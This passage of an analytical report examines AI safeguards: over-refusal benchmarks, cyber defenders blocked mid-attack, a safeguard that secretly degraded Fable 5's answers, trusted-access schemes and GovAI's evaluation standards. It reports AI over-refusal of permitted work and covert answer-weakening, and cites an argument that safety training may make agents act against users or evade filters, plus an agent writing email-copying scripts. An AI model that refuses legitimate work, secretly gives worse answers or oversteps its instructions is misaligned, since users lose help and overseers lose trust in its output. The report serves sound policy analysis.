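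*RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on identical biology research questions and found refusal rates from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent, but a high rate did not reliably indicate good judgment. A better measure is the share of dangerous questions a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything scores 0. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results in the other test would give 0.964 − 0.237 = 0.727. Grok 4.20 had the best score in *RefusalBench*, 0.787, although it ranked only seventh for refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent lower than earlier versions and was no better at spotting dangerous requests.

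Both tests count refusals, but neither estimates how much research the refusals delay or prevent. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work, but gives no figure.

### Defenders refused during an attack

A delay does more harm when an intruder is already inside the network. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), published by Cisco's security research group Talos, is named for the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate work. Bianco's main example is Hugging Face, which he says responded more slowly to the July break-in because it switched to an open-weight model. Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, and Bianco doubts that most organisations could make the same switch during an attack.

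He overstates his case when he claims that attackers face no such penalty. An attacker who turns to an open-weight model usually gets weaker help, as Kimi K3's results in the July hacking tests showed. But reading logs and taking apart malicious software may need less ability than breaking into a network, so a defender might lose little by using a weaker model for those jobs. Bianco recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse and keep a fallback ready, which would also reduce the harm that safeguards do.

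Developers accept that the problem exists. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across frontier models. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI says its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work, and it gives the results of an internal test of advanced hacking requests, such as linking several exploits together or getting round a login:

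| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, for vetted defenders, with the outer filters off | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained to refuse less | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference here, because GPT-5.6 Sol's training led it to refuse. A developer that wants to help this group has to change the model as well as the filters. Few defenders make these requests, and criminals would also want them answered, so 98.5 per cent is not a false-alarm rate. The test measures only whether a model responded, not the quality of its answer.

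### The hidden limit in Fable 5

Anthropic secretly weakened Fable 5's answers about frontier-model development for only a few days, but this raised a separate objection, that a safeguard can mislead the people it affects. AI Central found the practice disclosed in one paragraph on page 13 of a 319-page system card. The limit also covered attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities into a smaller model. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

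Anthropic explained why it hid the safeguard in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so it has to be robust, and building a robust one takes time. The company thought it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and launch sooner, with very few false alarms.

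Attackers who probe a model can learn something from every visible refusal. But Fable 5 notified users when it blocked requests about hacking and biology, where a successful attacker could do more immediate harm, so secrecy is hard to justify for AI development alone. A user who knows about a refusal can rephrase the question or try another model. A programmer who unknowingly receives a worse answer may build on it, and a researcher comparing models may publish a wrong result. The damage also extends beyond the 0.03 per cent, because anyone who gets a poor answer can reasonably wonder whether it was deliberate.

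When Anthropic apologised, it switched to sending these requests openly to Opus 4.8 but kept the restriction, which Willison would have preferred it to drop.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the non-profit Fast.ai, objected to who benefits from Anthropic's limit. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he proposed reversing the rule, so that the company with the top-ranked model would promise not to use it for frontier AI work and everyone else would be free to. Howard thought this would by definition keep the frontier from advancing, but it wouldn't, because a rival could use the top model to build a better one. His objection is stronger than his proposal, because the limit did handicap Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic presented it as a way to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

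### Who gets the stronger version

When a restriction allows exceptions, someone has the power to decide who gets them. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says Anthropic's staged release of Mythos was ad hoc and succeeded only because one company chose to act responsibly. Another company could choose partners for commercial reasons, and those partners would then find flaws and sell protection that their competitors could not match.

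An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for rejecting applicants, including the risk that they might pass the model's abilities on or be forced to give someone access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These precautions against misuse are sensible, but they require a lot of judgment, and they mean that a private company, sometimes together with the US government, helps decide which countries' banks and power stations get the best protection. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, but Anthropic describes no independent appeal.

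Restrictions on the public also leave the developer's own access untouched. Limiting the strongest models to fewer people is meant to guard against epidemics and mass hacking, but it could worsen what Guest and colleagues call the bad principal problem, in which a developer or government itself intends harm.

### Whether misuse training makes models misbehave

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argued that making models do what people want may make misuse easier. In a LessWrong post of 22 November 2026, *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that*, simeon_c argued that preventing misuse can also make models less willing to do what people want. The post starts from an incident in which an AI agent in effect refused a request from his co-founder, Davidad.

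He argues that developers train models to resist persistent, skilled attempts to get forbidden help more firmly than any human could. To resist every disguised request, the model has to treat anything near a forbidden subject as suspect. In his view, it then becomes "paranoid" on those subjects and may act against a legitimate user. He suspects that classifiers could have a similar effect, because a triggered filter ends the agent's run, which gives the agent a reason to avoid being stopped.

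He therefore wants developers to remove most cybersecurity safeguards while helping companies strengthen their defences. For biology, he would keep the classifiers but drop the training that changes the model's values. He calls this a best guess and asks for experiments first.

His evidence is one incident, and he reports no experiment. Refusal is also the mildest form of the behaviour he fears. Training a model to refuse can make it refuse too much, a known fault that Marshall and colleagues measured. To support his claim, he would need cases where the training leads a model to deceive a user, seize control or do damage.

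The best support is OpenAI's suspicion that training against hidden malicious instructions led its agent to write the email-copying scripts the company had disclosed four days earlier. That training has a different purpose from training against misuse, but the suspicion shows that a developer takes this kind of mechanism seriously.

The July break-ins suggest the opposite, at least for filters and instructions, because OpenAI's agents ran without the usual ones. OpenAI partly blamed training that rewarded cheating, which is unrelated to refusals. However, the Claude models in Anthropic's incidents still had their safety training, so the incidents do not rule out that this training can cause harm.

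One of his proposed experiments would ask models for help with tasks ranging from hacking to unrelated subjects and measure how badly they behave on each. He predicts that bad behavior will rise steeply as the tasks get closer to hacking. That would not show that safeguards cause the behavior, because hacking tasks also give an agent more reason and more opportunity to overstep. A better test, which he also proposes, would compare versions of a model with different amounts of safety training and different filters on the same tasks. If the versions with less safety training behaved better, he would have evidence that safeguards contribute to the bad behavior.

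His test for removing cybersecurity safeguards is weaker still. If developers found that closed models had enabled more than half of recent critical incidents, he would remove the safeguards trained into the models. But suppose closed models enabled 60 of 100 incidents and their safeguards prevented another 200. Under his rule, developers would remove the safeguards, and incidents could triple. The decision should depend on how many attacks would have happened without the safeguards, which can't be determined from a count of known incidents.

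### Trusted access

Trusted access can reduce false alarms without loosening a model for everyone, provided that other forms of oversight replace the safeguards the developer relaxes for vetted users. There is a strong reason to do this, because the rarer harmful requests are, the more false alarms there are for each one caught. If vetting reduced the share of harmful requests to 1 in 10 million, the classifier in the earlier example would wrongly block about 105,000 requests for every harmful one it caught.

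Anthropic and OpenAI both run such schemes for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out its terms as of early December 2026, and OpenAI's help pages describe its scheme, Daybreak.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Entry level | Defense Access, for organisations and individuals | Daybreak Blue, for organisations and individuals |
| Higher levels | Red Team Access, up to 75 users; Specialized Access, up to 25 users, for testing systems such as power grids | Daybreak Red, with separate approval for the strongest cyber model |
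| What changes | Fewer blocks on Claude models, including Mythos, according to level | Fewer refusals on some general models; Red adds models trained for hacking tasks |
| Newest flagship at entry level | Mythos 5.2, with some safeguards relaxed | GPT-6.2 Astra, with standard safeguards |
| Use on behalf of customers | With separate approval, if customers cannot prompt the model | Not allowed within Daybreak; a separate partner programme exists |
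| Main oversight | Stored data, human review of flagged activity, security rules for each level | Identity checks, monitoring, legal declarations, account security |

Both companies reserve their higher levels of access for organisations. When an in-house team wants to test its employer's systems by attacking them, Anthropic asks for proof of a security programme, the team leader's name, and confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. At all levels, Anthropic still forbids mass destruction of data, extortion and physical damage, among other things.

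An individual applying to Anthropic needs a government photo ID and a description of the work, and may have to take a live selfie. These checks establish who the person is, but Anthropic still has to guess what they intend to do. It aims to decide on these applications within two days and on Red Team applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed the Red Team decisions. Either wait is too long for a hospital under attack, so defenders have to apply before they need help.

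OpenAI is more cautious than Anthropic about its newest models. A defender approved only for Daybreak Blue gets GPT-6.2 Astra with the ordinary safeguards, while Anthropic lets entry-level users reach its strongest model with some safeguards removed. A vetting mistake could therefore do more damage under Anthropic's approach, but a small water company or a volunteer who maintains widely used software gets more help. OpenAI also reduces refusals only for requests where someone turns that setting on, which may keep an employee from using the less restricted model by accident.

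The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework governs how capable a model is, not who may use it. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber below its Critical threshold, so the framework did not block a model trained to refuse less. A great deal therefore depends on how well users are vetted, which the framework does not measure.

In biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits access to organisations whose research fits their stated mission. They must appoint someone to watch for insider threats and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI offers its specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, only through trusted access, and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework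 for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for specialised biological software, with stricter checks on users of riskier tools.

Trusted access can fail in several ways:

- **Stolen accounts.** Anthropic makes members replace their access keys every seven days, but the intrusions in its September report show that an attacker with a stolen key may need only hours. From 15 December, Anthropic's entry level will no longer allow long-lived keys.
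- **Insiders.** A vetted laboratory may employ someone who means harm. If 20,000 people had access and 1 in 10,000 turned out to be dangerous each year, the developer could expect two such cases a year.
- **Unchecked promises.** Applicants declare that they have the required security controls. A declaration gives the company a legal remedy afterwards, but does not prove that the controls exist.
- **Missing records.** Anthropic stores data so that it can detect misuse, but organisations already exempt from storage for Fable or Mythos can join without it. Their secrets are safer, and a misuser among them is harder to catch.
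- **Accidents.** A background check does nothing to stop an agent that oversteps its instructions. OpenAI says models with reduced safeguards carry added risk from misalignment as well as misuse. It strongly encourages customers to use a mode that reviews an agent's risky actions before they happen, but does not require it.

Developers can also share a model's results without giving users direct access to the model. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues that the risk is greatest when a malicious user can steer a model directly. A customer whose scanner runs on Mythos 5 receives a list of flaws and suggested patches, and cannot ask for an exploit. This removes much of the danger, though a list of flaws is still useful to an attacker. Anthropic says the product scans code the customer owns, so safety depends heavily on checking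 ownership, which may be difficult when anyone can copy open-source code.

### What a developer would have to show

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* starts from the problem that nobody has an agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards work. Its seven recommendations ask developers to:

1. Test safeguards on shared benchmarks and report the results for each category of biological risk, together with the rate of false alarms.
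2. Report in a standard form how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs once they have.
3. Judge the safeguards separately for each major way of offering the model, since a public app and a vetted programme may protect the same model differently.
4. Say how the safeguards will tighten as the model gives more biological help, even if it stays within the same capability level.
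5. Report how they reassess the safeguards when new findings emerge.
6. Set up trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more useful to science.
7. Add other oversight wherever they relax the restrictions on the model itself.

The first recommendation matters most to people whom a safeguard wrongly blocks. Anthropic reports about 55 per cent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2, but that count cannot support its claim that the safeguards are just as robust. In the earlier example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 to 0.45 per cent would reduce total blocks by about 55 per cent. Total blocks would still fall by about 55 per cent if the classifier also caught only half the harmful requests instead of 95 per cent, because so few requests are harmful. To check the claim, an outsider needs both error rates, measured on questions the developer did not choose.

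GovAI says its recommendations are not a complete guide to whether safeguards are adequate, because current tests focus on the model and largely miss access controls and monitoring. It outlines "safeguard levels" that would cover all three and rate how well a model is protected against different kinds of attackers. The report has not gone through formal peer review.

The recommendations set a demanding but workable test for relaxing a restriction. Suppose a developer wants to let verified virologists ask the 149 questions that Marshall and colleagues would open to them. It would first show that its classifier blocks these questions often enough to delay their work. It would then test how much the model's answers help people of different skill levels, compared with the literature and other available models. The Active Site trial shows why written tests alone would not be enough to measure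 this.

Next, the developer would attack the remaining safeguards with this one switched off, because their apparent strength may have depended on it. It would also test whether someone with a stolen laboratory account could move from the permitted questions to the forbidden ones. Account checks and monitoring would have to make up for what the classifier no longer blocks, and the results would apply only to the vetted programme. A public release would need a separate, much stronger case, since the developer would know nothing about most of the users.

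The developer would also have to keep testing after the change. When Marshall and colleagues put risky questions to GPT-5.5, it refused 67.2 per cent in May and 52.3 per cent on 2 July. Their test cannot show whether OpenAI intended the drop. Under GovAI's fifth recommendation, a developer would explain such a change itself. It could also name in advance the test result that would make it restore the safeguard.
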